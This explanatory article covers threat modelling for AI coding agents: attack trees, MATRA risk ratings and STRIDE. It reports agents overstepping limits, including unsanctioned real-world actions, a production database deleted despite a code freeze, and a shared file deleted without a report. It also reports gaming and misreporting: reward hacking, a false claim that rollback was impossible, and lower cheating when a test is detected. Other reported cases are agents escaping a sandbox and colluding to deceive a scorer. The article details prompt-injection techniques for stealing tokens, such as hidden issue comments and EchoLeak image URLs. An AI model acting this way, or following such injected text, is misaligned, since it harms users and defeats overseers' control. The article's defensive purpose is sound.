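These incidents did not depend entirely on one misconfigured test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a separate case in which AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The behaviour is not confined to Claude. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out such attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, although every action in that study was simulated.

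For ordinary coding work, this evidence is indirect. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is plausible, because a model that has spent hours breaking into machines on instruction is in a different position from one fixing a test. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

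Two of the findings seem more likely to carry over, one of which is about dead ends. An internal research model began attacking neighbouring systems after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic replayed that moment and gave the model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns every time. Coding agents also reach dead ends, such as a missing credential or a service that is down, and many have no equally clear way to stop.

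Anthropic also inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript limiting the model to the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three turns separated them. A rule in AGENTS.md may be hundreds of tool calls old by the time it matters. The effect may fade more slowly in a normal session, since this transcript was already full of harmful actions, but a team should not rely on a rule just because the agent has read it.

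### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, is closer to everyday work. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent meets the measure of success without doing the job properly. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over the scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

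| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The top and bottom of this table differ by a factor of almost 80, so a likelihood rating for overreach means little unless it is tied to a specific model. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests that the version matters too. But the order among the best models is uncertain, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

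Cheating is also a broader category than security harm. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary as cheating. In a coding project, much of this would show up as a weakened test, which harms the product but doesn't give anyone access to anything. Some of it is destructive, though. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

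Test results may also understate misbehaviour in real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) measured how often Claude models cheated in an environment built to tempt them. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This result is tentative, as it comes from a few days' work on one environment. If it holds more widely, a model that detects signs of a test will look safer than it is. On peralice's own unfinished benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, while Gray Swan has the two tied, so the rates evidently depend a good deal on the scenarios.

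### A deleted production database

The best-known case of a coding agent destroying data took place in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that emptied the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not roll the deletion back, but the rollback worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

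Nobody had attacked the agent, but it is less clear whether it made a mistake or overreached. Destroying the data did not help with the task, which suggests a mistake, but the agent also broke an explicit instruction. Its own explanation, that it had panicked on seeing empty query results, is weak evidence either way. Anthropic found that such answers change with the wording of the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the question came as a private note that no operator would read.

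A single case shows that the outcome can happen in ordinary coding, outside a hacking exercise. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified the events. The model labelled 622 reports as destructive actions, 237 as unauthorised access and 217 as reward hacking, with some reports under several labels. It rated 121 incidents as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and nearly four in five as minor or negligible.

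These numbers are not enough to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions produced no report. Deletions are probably overrepresented, because people are more likely to notice a missing database than a weakened test.

### Should a team treat the agent as an adversary?

Apache Magpie classes the model as a "semi-trusted executor", which follows instructions but can make mistakes or be influenced by an attacker. It makes sense for agent-guard, the program that inspects the model's shell commands, to treat injected commands and mistakes alike because it has access only to the command. Otherwise it would have to infer the cause, and an attacker would try to mislead it.

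Other parts of the same threat model do depend on the cause. For example, an agent can switch off one of agent-guard's rules by adding an override to its command. The override stays visible in the transcript, and an agent that has merely made a mistake is unlikely to add one. But Magpie's maintainers state that the overrides are no control against a steered agent. They also say that limiting which skill may call which operation "does not stop a determined agent". The model has no persona for overreach, because P6 goes wrong only after reading external content. The enforcement software would treat an overreaching agent the same way, but the personas would not prompt a reviewer to think of one.

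GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes the company's agentic workflows, goes further. GitHub assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and abuse the legitimate ones. The document mentions buggy and prompt-injected agents together, and separately warns that agents are determined to accomplish their tasks by any means. GitHub built its isolation and its checks on writes around the assumption that the agent will misbehave, so the same defences apply whether the cause is prompt injection, a mistake or overreach.

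Others keep the causes separate. MATRA, a risk assessment method for agent systems, scores an accidental database error separately. The OWASP Top 10 for agents has separate entries for Agent Goal Hijack and Rogue Agents, the second being the closest it has to overreach. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, reproduces OWASP's mapping from these entries to AIUC-1, an audited security standard for agents. The two entries share only two of their six primary requirements, preventing unauthorised agent actions and restricting unsafe tool calls. Logging is a primary requirement for Rogue Agents but only a supporting one for Agent Goal Hijack.

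"Adversary" is in some ways too strong a word for the agents in these incidents. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 25 cases that combine overreach with deception. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

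The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is more worrying. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents escaped an offline sandbox during a security benchmark in July 2026 and attacked the company. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board to find ways to deceive the scorer. Magpie relies on the harness's sandbox and treats defects in it as the vendor's responsibility. Relying on the sandbox is riskier when the agent is trying to escape than when it only makes mistakes.

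### Where one set of controls is enough

Limits on access are the strongest case for using the same controls whatever the cause. An agent without production credentials cannot empty the production database, whether it has read a planted notice, misread an error message or run out of permitted ways to finish. Replit's separation of databases works this way. Anthropic likewise believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple hardening of the environment in an experiment on tool-using agents reduced exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without making the agents worse at their tasks. This implies a fall from about 6.5% of episodes to 0.8%.

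How well a control works depends more on the source of the harm when the control relies on the agent's explanations. An agent that has made a mistake will usually describe its plan accurately, so a reviewer has a fair chance of spotting the error. But an attacker can write the planted text so that the agent gives a reassuring reason, and an overreaching agent may come up with one itself. When Anthropic tested a reasoning monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A reviewer should therefore look at the command and what it will affect before reading why the agent wants to run it.

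Some useful controls address only one or two of the causes of harm. Filtering hostile text out of web pages does not prevent the agent's own mistakes. Giving the agent a clear way to abandon a task helps against overreach, but an attacker can instruct the agent not to use it. Backups help with any deletion, but not with a stolen key. A team that plans only for an adversary could easily neglect backups and a way to abandon tasks, though both are easy to provide.

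### Why the likelihoods differ

One likelihood grade cannot cover accidents, attackers and agents pursuing a task, because they differ in how likely they are to reach a system's weakest point. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten routes lead from an agent to a production database and the team has closed nine. If a mistake is equally likely to take any route, it takes the open one a tenth of the time, so the team has prevented 90% of such accidents. An attacker who knows all ten routes will use the open one, so closing the other nine has achieved little. An agent that needs the database for its task and tries five different routes at random has an even chance of finding the open one.

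Mythos 5 behaved much like the agent that keeps trying. It took about 1,300 actions between deciding to use PyPI and publishing the package. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and briefly tried to obtain money to pay for one, before finding a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI's blocklist would have stopped most people who arrived by accident, but the model kept trying long enough to find a gap in it.

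The likelihoods also depend on different things. Mistakes should increase with use, and a team can count them in its own logs. Attacks depend on who can reach the agent's inputs and what they might gain. Overreach seems to depend heavily on whether an honest solution is available. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never used exploits on standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. A team that measures overreach only on routine repairs may therefore underestimate its likelihood on jobs where agents get stuck.

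Overreach may also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. If ten agents share a repository, a team cannot treat their chances of overreach as independent, because one agent's edited test may become an example for the other nine.

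The threat model should have separate entries for steering, mistake and overreach involving the signing key. All three can list the same main control, denying the agent write access to the key. The rating for steering depends on who can submit a test file, the rating for mistake on how often the agent edits nearby files, and the rating for overreach on which model the team is running and how often that model meets a test it cannot honestly pass.

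## How is an attack tree for a coding agent built?

A threat-model entry such as "an outsider steers the agent into replacing the signing key" names a harm and a cause, and an attack tree adds the steps between them. The team writes the harmful outcome at the top and asks what would have to happen for it to occur. It then asks the same about each answer until every branch ends in a concrete step in the team's own system.

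### Root, AND, OR and leaf

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method using the example of a safe. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, opening the safe. Below it are four ways to do that: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly. Any one of them is enough, so the root is an OR node. Further down the tree, an attacker can learn the combination by eavesdropping, but only if the owner says it aloud and the attacker is listening. Eavesdropping is therefore an AND node, which succeeds only if all of its children do. A node without children is a leaf.

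The simplest calculation marks each leaf as possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if any of its children is, and an AND node only if all of them are. In Schneier's sample tree, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. The marks depend on the attacker, since organised criminals will consider bribery but bored graduate students usually won't.

*Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) gave attack trees an exact meaning. It defines an attack as a collection of leaves that together reach the goal, and the meaning of a tree as the set of all its attacks. The paper's example tree for breaking into a building has three attacks: steal the key and open the door, force the lock and open the door, or pick the lock and open the door.

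Under this definition, two trees that look different can represent the same attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk show that two rules are enough to turn any tree into any other tree with the same attacks. One rule merges an AND node into the AND node above it. The other replaces an AND node that contains a choice with a separate AND node for each option. Two colleagues who draw different trees can therefore check whether they disagree about the attacks or only about the layout.

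### From a harmful outcome to the leaves

Schneier's method is to list the attacker's goals, think of every attack that could achieve each one, repeat this down the tree, and give the result to someone else to extend, possibly over several months. The method doesn't specify what belongs on each level. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) defines the levels for agent systems.

The method starts with the usual data flow diagram and list of assets, and keeps only the threat sources that have a credible motive and a way in. The team then asks how badly a loss of each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability would hurt the business. They turn the serious losses into impact scenarios, each with an asset, a type of loss and a concrete harm.

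An impact scenario is the root of a tree, which the team extends in three stages:

1. It splits the root into objectives that must all succeed.
2. It looks up techniques for each objective in catalogues such as OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS.
3. It follows the paths in the data flow diagram to find where each technique could occur in this system. These places are the leaves, which Van hamme and colleagues call attack vectors.

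The method's worked example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In the scenario, a developer who runs an online booking service lets the agent answer customers' emails, run shell commands and query the production database. The developer gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The analysis produces a list of seven assets and nine impact scenarios.

In one scenario, a malicious customer tries to obtain other customers' personal data. The attacker has two objectives, steering the model and getting the data out. To get the data out, the agent could send it with a tool or put it into a web address in its Telegram reply. The leaves under sending with a tool include a web request from the shell and an email. The leaves under the Telegram reply are an image, which the app fetches automatically, and a link, which someone has to click.

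The last stage is worth the effort because leaves under the same technique can respond differently to the same mitigation. OpenClaw's shell commands can run inside a sandbox, but its messaging tool always runs outside it. Cutting off the sandbox's network therefore blocks the web request but not the email. A tree that ended at "the agent sends the data with a tool" would hide this difference.

The objectives depend on the type of loss. The attacker has to steer the model and make it either carry out an unauthorised action, for a loss of integrity, or use too many resources, for a loss of availability. Accidents have the same structure, except that unexpected model behaviour replaces steering. For example, a developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a database command that leaves out the "unpaid" condition. Paying customers lose their bookings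 only if the agent makes this mistake and has permission to change the records.

### Writing a root that can be tested

Schneider, whose name is unfortunately close to Schneier's, considers the root the hard part. A root like "attacker compromises the agent" leads to equally vague branches, and the workshop turns into a list of every control that anyone has heard of. Schneider's remedy is the evil user story, which borrows the format that product teams use to describe features:

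> As a \<persona\>, I want to \<goal\>, so that \<impact\>.

The persona identifies where the attack starts, the goal becomes the top of the tree, and the impact is needed later for the rating. Schneider also suggests writing two personas for each agent, one that goes rogue and one that an attacker has turned against its user. If nobody can think of a persona for a story, Schneider regards the story as "not a threat, just a worry".

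That last rule is too strict for accidents. The agent that cancelled the paid bookings had no goal that would fit the story, yet it caused real harm. A MATRA-style impact scenario works better in such cases because it needs only an asset, a loss and a harm.

The format helps with attacks because the team must name an end state that someone can check, such as "An outsider obtains the repository token." To check this one, the team can put a worthless token into a copy of its system, run an attack, and see whether the token arrives outside the copy.

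### The running example

That root comes from a real attempt. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub for text that the website hides from people but agents receive in full. One attack they found is issue 28575, opened in July 2026 in gemini-cli, the repository of Google's coding agent.

The issue's web page shows an ordinary bug report about keys that contain special characters. The raw text also contains an HTML comment addressed to the agent that checks new issues for duplicates. The comment describes a fake maintenance mode in which the agent must use its shell tool to copy the GitHub token of the workflow (GitHub's name for an automated job in a build pipeline) into the environment that later steps of the same job can read. Following these instructions, the agent would first encode the token, so that GitHub does not recognise it and mask it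 in the logs, and then store it under a name that resembles the agent's normal output. Any later step that printed or posted this value would publish the token.

There is no evidence that the attack worked. Nakibly and Babo replayed it offline against five models with simulated tools, and none carried it out, although each model gave only one response. The comment names the project's real agent and shell tool, so they conclude that its author had studied the workflow.

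The running example keeps this mechanism but simplifies the project. A public repository has a workflow that starts an agent whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request. The agent assigns labels, looks for duplicates and can post comments. It has a shell, a few plugins and unrestricted network access. An environment variable holds a token with write access to the repository, and anyone can read the workflow's logs. The evil user story is "As an outsider with a GitHub account, I want to obtain the agent's token so that I can change the project's code."

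```
ROOT: An outsider obtains the repository token  (AND)
├─ Objective 1: Steer the agent  (OR)
│  ├─ L1  Hidden comment in an issue
│  ├─ L2  Text in a pull request
│  └─ L3  Malicious plugin
├─ Objective 2: Get hold of the token
│  └─ L4  Read it from the environment
└─ Objective 3: Send the token out  (OR)
   ├─ L5  Public comment
   ├─ L6  Network request
   └─ L7  Workflow log
```

Van hamme and colleagues would use two objectives here. The example makes reading the token a separate objective because a team can prevent that step without changing the other two. The example also omits the level of techniques, where indirect prompt injection would sit above L1 and L2 and a supply chain attack above L3. Under Mauw and Oostdijk's rules, omitting that level does not change the set of attacks.

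Most of the leaves have a precedent. L1 is the method described in issue 28575. For L2, Nakibly and Babo cite earlier demonstrations in which pull request titles and issue comments were enough to extract credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot agents running in workflows. For L3, the Plugin4Shell flaw showed how a reviewed plugin could be swapped out. For L6, an issue in OpenAI's Codex repository contained hidden instructions for the labelling agent to contact an outside server.

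For L3, the example assumes that plugins contain only instructions. A plugin with its own code could read the token and send it out without steering the model, so the tree would need another branch directly under the root.

L7 is also simpler than the real case. In issue 28575, the agent would have stored the token, and a later step would have had to print it. A team with such a workflow should replace L7 with an AND node that has both actions as children, because the team could prevent either one.

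The tree's single root represents only one of the goals an attacker might have. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in issues and pull requests, 19 tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to use the agent for a side job, and 8 tried to forge its verdict, for instance to get an issue past triage. Each goal needs its own tree, although the branch for steering the agent could appear in all of them.

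### Counting the attacks

Mauw and Oostdijk's definition gives the exact list of attacks in the example. The attack set of a leaf contains one attack, the leaf itself. The set of an OR node is the union of its children's sets. For an AND node, they take one attack from each child and join them, in every possible combination. They write this operation as

*V* ⊗ *W* = { *v* ⊎ *w* : *v* ∈ *V*, *w* ∈ *W* },

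where ⊎ joins two collections and keeps duplicates, since an attack may need the same step twice. The running example is then

{{L1}, {L2}, {L3}} ⊗ {{L4}} ⊗ {{L5}, {L6}, {L7}},

which has 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 members:

| | Public comment | Network request | Workflow log |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden comment in an issue** | L1, L4, L5 | L1, L4, L6 | L1, L4, L7 |
| **Text in a pull request** | L2, L4, L5 | L2, L4, L6 | L2, L4, L7 |
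| **Malicious plugin** | L3, L4, L5 | L3, L4, L6 | L3, L4, L7 |

Issue 28575 is the attack in the top right corner. L4, reading the token, occurs in all nine attacks, and every other leaf occurs in three. Preventing the agent from reading the token therefore eliminates all nine attacks, while preventing network requests leaves six by which the outsider can still reach the root.

The number grows quickly. If someone notices that the token is also in a file on disk, the tree gains one leaf under Objective 2 and the count doubles to 18. The example also shows the main weakness of any attack tree: it contains only what somebody thought of. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues consulted limit their trees. They point out that the structure at least makes a gap easy to locate, because a new way to read the token belongs under Objective 2 and doesn't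 change the other branches.

The count of nine combinations is correct only if every way of steering the agent works with every way out. If the workflow for pull requests could not post comments, the combination L2, L4, L5 would be impossible, and the team would have to split the tree into two branches to exclude it.

The tree also doesn't record the order of the steps. The agent has to read the token before it can send it out, but the attack L1, L4, L5 is an unordered set. Later versions of attack trees add a sequential AND, whose children have to happen in a given order. This is useful when a team relies on detection, because an alarm when the agent reads the token helps only if someone can react before the agent sends it.

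Teams often want to calculate a value for the root from the values of the leaves, such as the cost of the cheapest attack. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that the tree and the list of attacks give the same value if the rule for AND distributes over the rule for OR, in the way that *a* × (*b* + *c*) equals *a* × *b* + *a* × *c*. The cost of the cheapest attack meets this condition, but the time needed to block every attack does not. Suppose blocking any one leaf of the example takes a day. In the tree, blocking Objective 1 takes three days, Objective 2 one day and Objective 3 three days. Blocking any one objective is enough, so the answer is one day. In the list, each of the nine attacks takes a day to block, so the answer is nine days, because the same change to L4 is counted nine times. A tool that treats the tree and the list as interchangeable will get such calculations wrong.

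### EchoLeak and the dispute about STRIDE

Each part of the running example works as intended. GitHub lets strangers open issues, the harness lets the agent use a shell, the workflow supplies a token for legitimate commands, and the logs are deliberately public. Schneider argues that reviewers who apply STRIDE to one component at a time can approve such a system because they don't examine how an attacker could chain the components together.

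Schneider's main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, which answers questions using a company's emails and files. An outsider could have stolen confidential data by sending one email, even though a component review might find that mailboxes require authentication, the system filters what it retrieves, and tools check permissions.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. The email contains instructions worded as a business request to its human recipient. Later, an employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents. It follows the instructions and writes sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's app loads the image automatically, which transmits the address and the details in it. The app accepts images only from approved domains, but one of them belongs to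 a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses on request. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, before the publication in June, and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Schneider's statement that "every step is working as designed" in such attacks is too strong for EchoLeak, which got past three defences. The email evaded Microsoft's classifier for catching injections. The image address evaded a filter that removed links in the usual format but missed an alternative one. The Teams service provided a way around a policy meant to block unknown servers. A careful review of the link filter alone could have found the missed format. Issue 28575 is similar, since its author had to get around GitHub's masking of secrets.

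A weaker version of Schneider's point still holds. An incomplete link filter looks like a minor bug until someone connects it to a system that mixes strangers' emails with confidential files. A reviewer who examines only one component may find the bug but give it a low priority.

Reviewers can apply STRIDE to a data flow or an entire path as well as to individual components, because its six categories are kinds of harm. Anyone who checks the path from the email to the outside server for information disclosure will see confidential text leaving the company. Schneider agrees that an attack like EchoLeak stands out when reviewers apply STRIDE to the path, and offers the scenario method as an addition to traditional threat modelling. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how people use STRIDE in practice. Schneider's evidence about that practice is experience from security reviews, and it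 does not include a count of the attacks that reviewers missed.

STRIDE leaves the reviewer to choose the attack paths. The tree supplies them by listing the nine attacks, and the reviewer can then use the STRIDE categories to check each attack for harms other than the one at the root.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, applies similar reasoning to a larger attack, in which a destructive instruction lies dormant in a widely used plugin or shared memory until an ordinary-looking message activates it in many agents at once. The combination could be catastrophic even though no single component is. Matsuoka also cautions that evidence for each step is not evidence for the whole path, which applies to every attack tree. Researchers have demonstrated the separate mechanisms, but Matsuoka found no public case of the complete attack up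 to 5 August 2026. Likewise, separate demonstrations of L1, L4 and L7 would not prove that anyone has obtained a token by combining them.

### When an attack graph fits better

In a strict tree, each node has one parent, so a step that serves several goals must appear several times. Mauw and Oostdijk let a node have more than one parent but do not allow cycles, in which a later step leads back to an earlier one.

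Attacks on coding agents can easily form cycles. In the running example, other agents may also read the public comment at L5. If the steered agent posts a comment with hidden instructions, it creates a new L1 for the next agent. A tree can show this cycle only by drawing each round separately, up to an arbitrary limit. Nakibly and Babo found 178 projects that already use such a channel legitimately, with 1,519 hidden notes that coordinate the projects' own agents. Anyone who can comment could imitate these notes, although Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real format.

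Cycles can also change the result. Matsuoka uses invented numbers to calculate how a malicious instruction spreads through two classes of agents. Neither class could sustain the spread alone, because each infected agent infects fewer than one other in its own class on average. But the classes also infect each other, which raises the overall growth factor to 1.092 per generation. The spread sustains itself at first if this factor is above one. Isolation and limits on what agents store reduce it to 0.381.

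An attack graph can represent shared steps and cycles. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) generates such graphs for systems with several agents, using an existing program called MulVAL. The analyst supplies facts, such as which agent receives the user's input, which agents pass data to each other, which model each one uses and which safeguards are missing. The analyst also supplies rules that state the conditions for an attack step, and MulVAL works out which steps are possible. A rule behaves like an AND node, because all its conditions must hold, and several rules with the same conclusion behave like an OR node.

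One test system is a trip planner with three agents. An attacker slips a recommendation for a malicious website into the user's request. The program derives that the first agent is open to injection. This conclusion is a condition for the next step, in which the research agent visits the website. That step is a condition for the last one, in which the itinerary sends the traveller to a dangerous place. In the other system, which answers emails, the program derives a conclusion about fetching a hostile email once and uses it in two later steps.

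The facts are also easier to maintain than a drawing. If the triage workflow loses its network access, the team deletes one fact and regenerates the graph.

The two case studies show that ATAG can represent known attacks, but not that it can find unknown ones, because Gandhi and colleagues wrote rules for particular attacks and then confirmed that the graphs contained them. Graphs in general have an advantage with cycles, but ATAG has not yet demonstrated it. Neither case study involves a cycle, and the published procedure for listing attack paths would never finish on one because it does not check whether it has already visited a step.

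For a single triage agent, a tree with seven leaves is a better choice than a graph because the people who have to approve the controls can read it without training. The possible cycle from L5 back to L1 can be described in a note beside the drawing. Once a project has several agents that act on each other's comments, that cycle becomes a main route of attack, and the team should switch to a graph.

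## How do likelihood and impact become a risk rating?

The attack tree in the running example shows nine ways for an outsider to obtain the repository token, but not whether the team should deal with this problem before the others on its list. To set priorities, the team grades how likely the harmful outcome is and how much damage it would do, then combines the two grades into a risk rating. MATRA does this with three small lookup tables.

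### MATRA's three tables

The people who run the business start by grading the impact of each possible loss. Van hamme and colleagues use three grades. Low means limited damage and an easy recovery. Moderate means noticeable losses and a recovery that takes extra resources. High means major disruption, large financial losses or serious harm to the organisation's reputation, and recovery is slow or impossible.

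The analyst then rates every leaf of the tree for likelihood, beginning with capability fit. This grade compares what the attacker can do with the skill that the step requires:

| Attacker's capability | Low skill required | Moderate skill required | High skill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | High | High | High |
| **Moderate** | High | High | Moderate |
| **Low** | High | Moderate | Low |

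The analyst also estimates the residual success likelihood, which is how probable it is that the step works despite the controls already in place. A leaf with no controls gets a High. Another table combines this grade with the capability fit to give the likelihood of the leaf:

| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Moderate | High | High |
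| **Moderate** | Low | Moderate | High |
| **Low** | Low | Low | Moderate |

The tree as a whole also needs a likelihood grade. Within each objective, the analyst takes the highest grade of any leaf, because the attacker will choose the easiest route. Across the objectives, the analyst takes the lowest of these grades, because every objective has to succeed:

likelihood of the root = min over objectives (max over the leaves of that objective).

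The last table combines this likelihood with the impact:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very High (9) |
| **Moderate** | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| **Low** | Very Low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

Each risk rating is the likelihood grade multiplied by the impact grade, with grades scored from 1 to 3. The ratings rank risks but don't measure their size, so a drop from 9 to 3 doesn't mean the risk has fallen by two thirds.

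### Rating the running example

Suppose the attacker is an outsider with a GitHub account and little skill, and the project has no controls. The attacker's capability is then Low, and the residual success likelihood is High for every leaf.

| Leaf | Skill required | Capability fit | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Hidden comment in an issue | Low | High | High |
| L2 Text in a pull request | Low | High | High |
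| L3 Malicious plugin | High | Low | Moderate |
| L4 Read the token from the environment | Low | High | High |
| L5 Public comment | Low | High | High |
| L6 Network request | Low | High | High |
| L7 Workflow log | Moderate | Moderate | High |

The skill grades are judgements. Writing an issue or a pull request takes an account and a plausible message. Once the agent follows that message, it reads the token and sends it out itself, so L4, L5 and L6 also require little skill. L7 is harder because the attacker has to understand the workflow and keep GitHub from masking the token. L3 is the hardest because the attacker must first gain control of a plugin that the project uses.

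Each of the three objectives has at least one leaf rated High, so the lowest of the three grades is High. The impact is also High, because the token lets its holder change the project's code, and anyone who installs the next release may run that change. The starting risk is therefore Very High (9).

Different judgements about L3 and L7 wouldn't change this result, because both objectives have other leaves rated High. But if the workflow stopped reading issues and pull requests, which let strangers reach the agent, the malicious plugin would be the only way to steer it. The likelihood would then be Moderate and the risk High (6).

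### The NIST method behind MATRA

Van hamme and colleagues base MATRA on NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US standards agency. NIST uses five grades instead of three, and gives each one a range of scores from 0 to 100. For errors and accidents, it also ties each grade to a frequency:

| Grade | Score | How often the error or accident happens |
|---|---|---|
| Very High | 96–100 | More than 100 times a year |
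| High | 80–95 | 10 to 100 times a year |
| Moderate | 21–79 | 1 to 10 times a year |
| Low | 5–20 | Less than once a year, but more than once in ten years |
| Very Low | 0–4 | Less than once in ten years |

For attacks, NIST considers how likely an adversary is to start one and how likely it is to do harm once started. MATRA's tables cover only the second likelihood. Van hamme and colleagues consider an attacker's intent and access when choosing which threat sources to include, then compare those sources by capability alone. The High in the running example therefore means that a low-skill outsider who tries will probably succeed. The rating doesn't measure how often someone tries, so a team needs other evidence to find that out.

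MATRA also combines a Moderate and a High into a High, while NIST's table for overall likelihood gives a Moderate. Under NIST's table, L7 would drop to Moderate even though the workflow had not changed.

NIST warns in a footnote that its likelihood scores are based on evidence, experience and judgement, and are not likelihoods in the statistical sense. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* calls this a cop-out that does not excuse "a violation of fundamental logic". The institute promotes its own quantitative method, but NIST's tables support the objection. They give a Moderate overall likelihood, which begins at 21, to an attack that is unlikely to start (a score of 5 to 20) and highly likely to do harm if it does (80 to 95). If the scores are percentages, this is impossible, because an attack cannot start and do harm more often than it starts.

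L3's Moderate rating similarly combines a Low capability fit with a High residual success. The contradiction is less strict in MATRA because capability fit isn't a probability, but the rating still seems too high for an attacker who lacks the necessary skill.

### MATRA's results for OpenClaw

Van hamme and colleagues report scores for three of the nine impact scenarios in their OpenClaw case study, and rate the impact High in all three.

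| Scenario | Threat source | Controls | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaves the company | Malicious customer | None | High | Very High (9) |
| | | Container without a network | High | Very High (9) |
| | | Also an email allow-list and cleaned-up replies | Low | Moderate (3) |
| Heavy queries stop bookings and payments | Competitor | None | High | Very High (9) |
| | | Query limits | Low | Moderate (3) |
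| The agent corrupts booking records | Accident | None | Moderate | High (6) |
| | | Read-only database role | Low | Moderate (3) |

The container blocks the shell's web requests but not emails or image addresses, so sending the data out and the total both stay High. The rating falls only when the team also restricts whom the agent may email and removes data-carrying web addresses from its replies. Steering the agent remains High throughout because the agent has to read customers' emails.

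The container doesn't help with the other two scenarios either, since the agent needs to reach the database to do its work. To stop the competitor, the team sets a time limit for each query, rejects queries estimated to use a lot of resources and caps the number of connections. A read-only role prevents the accident by taking away the agent's permission to change records.

These results are a useful demonstration of the method, but some of the lower scores are hard to derive from the tables. A leaf that requires little skill has a High capability fit for every attacker, and a High fit always gives a likelihood of at least Moderate, however good the controls. Yet in the published scores, the likelihood of every way of sending the data out falls to Low. Because the malicious customer has low capability, this can happen only if each of these leaves requires at least moderate skill, but Van hamme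 and colleagues describe the attack as needing no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message.

The competitor has moderate capability, so the heavy queries can be rated Low likelihood only if they require high skill. But one of them is a full table scan, which a beginner's query can cause. If these leaves were rated as low-skill, both scenarios would be rated High (6) instead of Moderate (3).

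The same floor applies to the running example, so no control can bring L4 below Moderate, even if it works almost every time. If a control makes the step impossible, for example by keeping the token out of the agent's environment, the team should delete the leaf instead of grading it.

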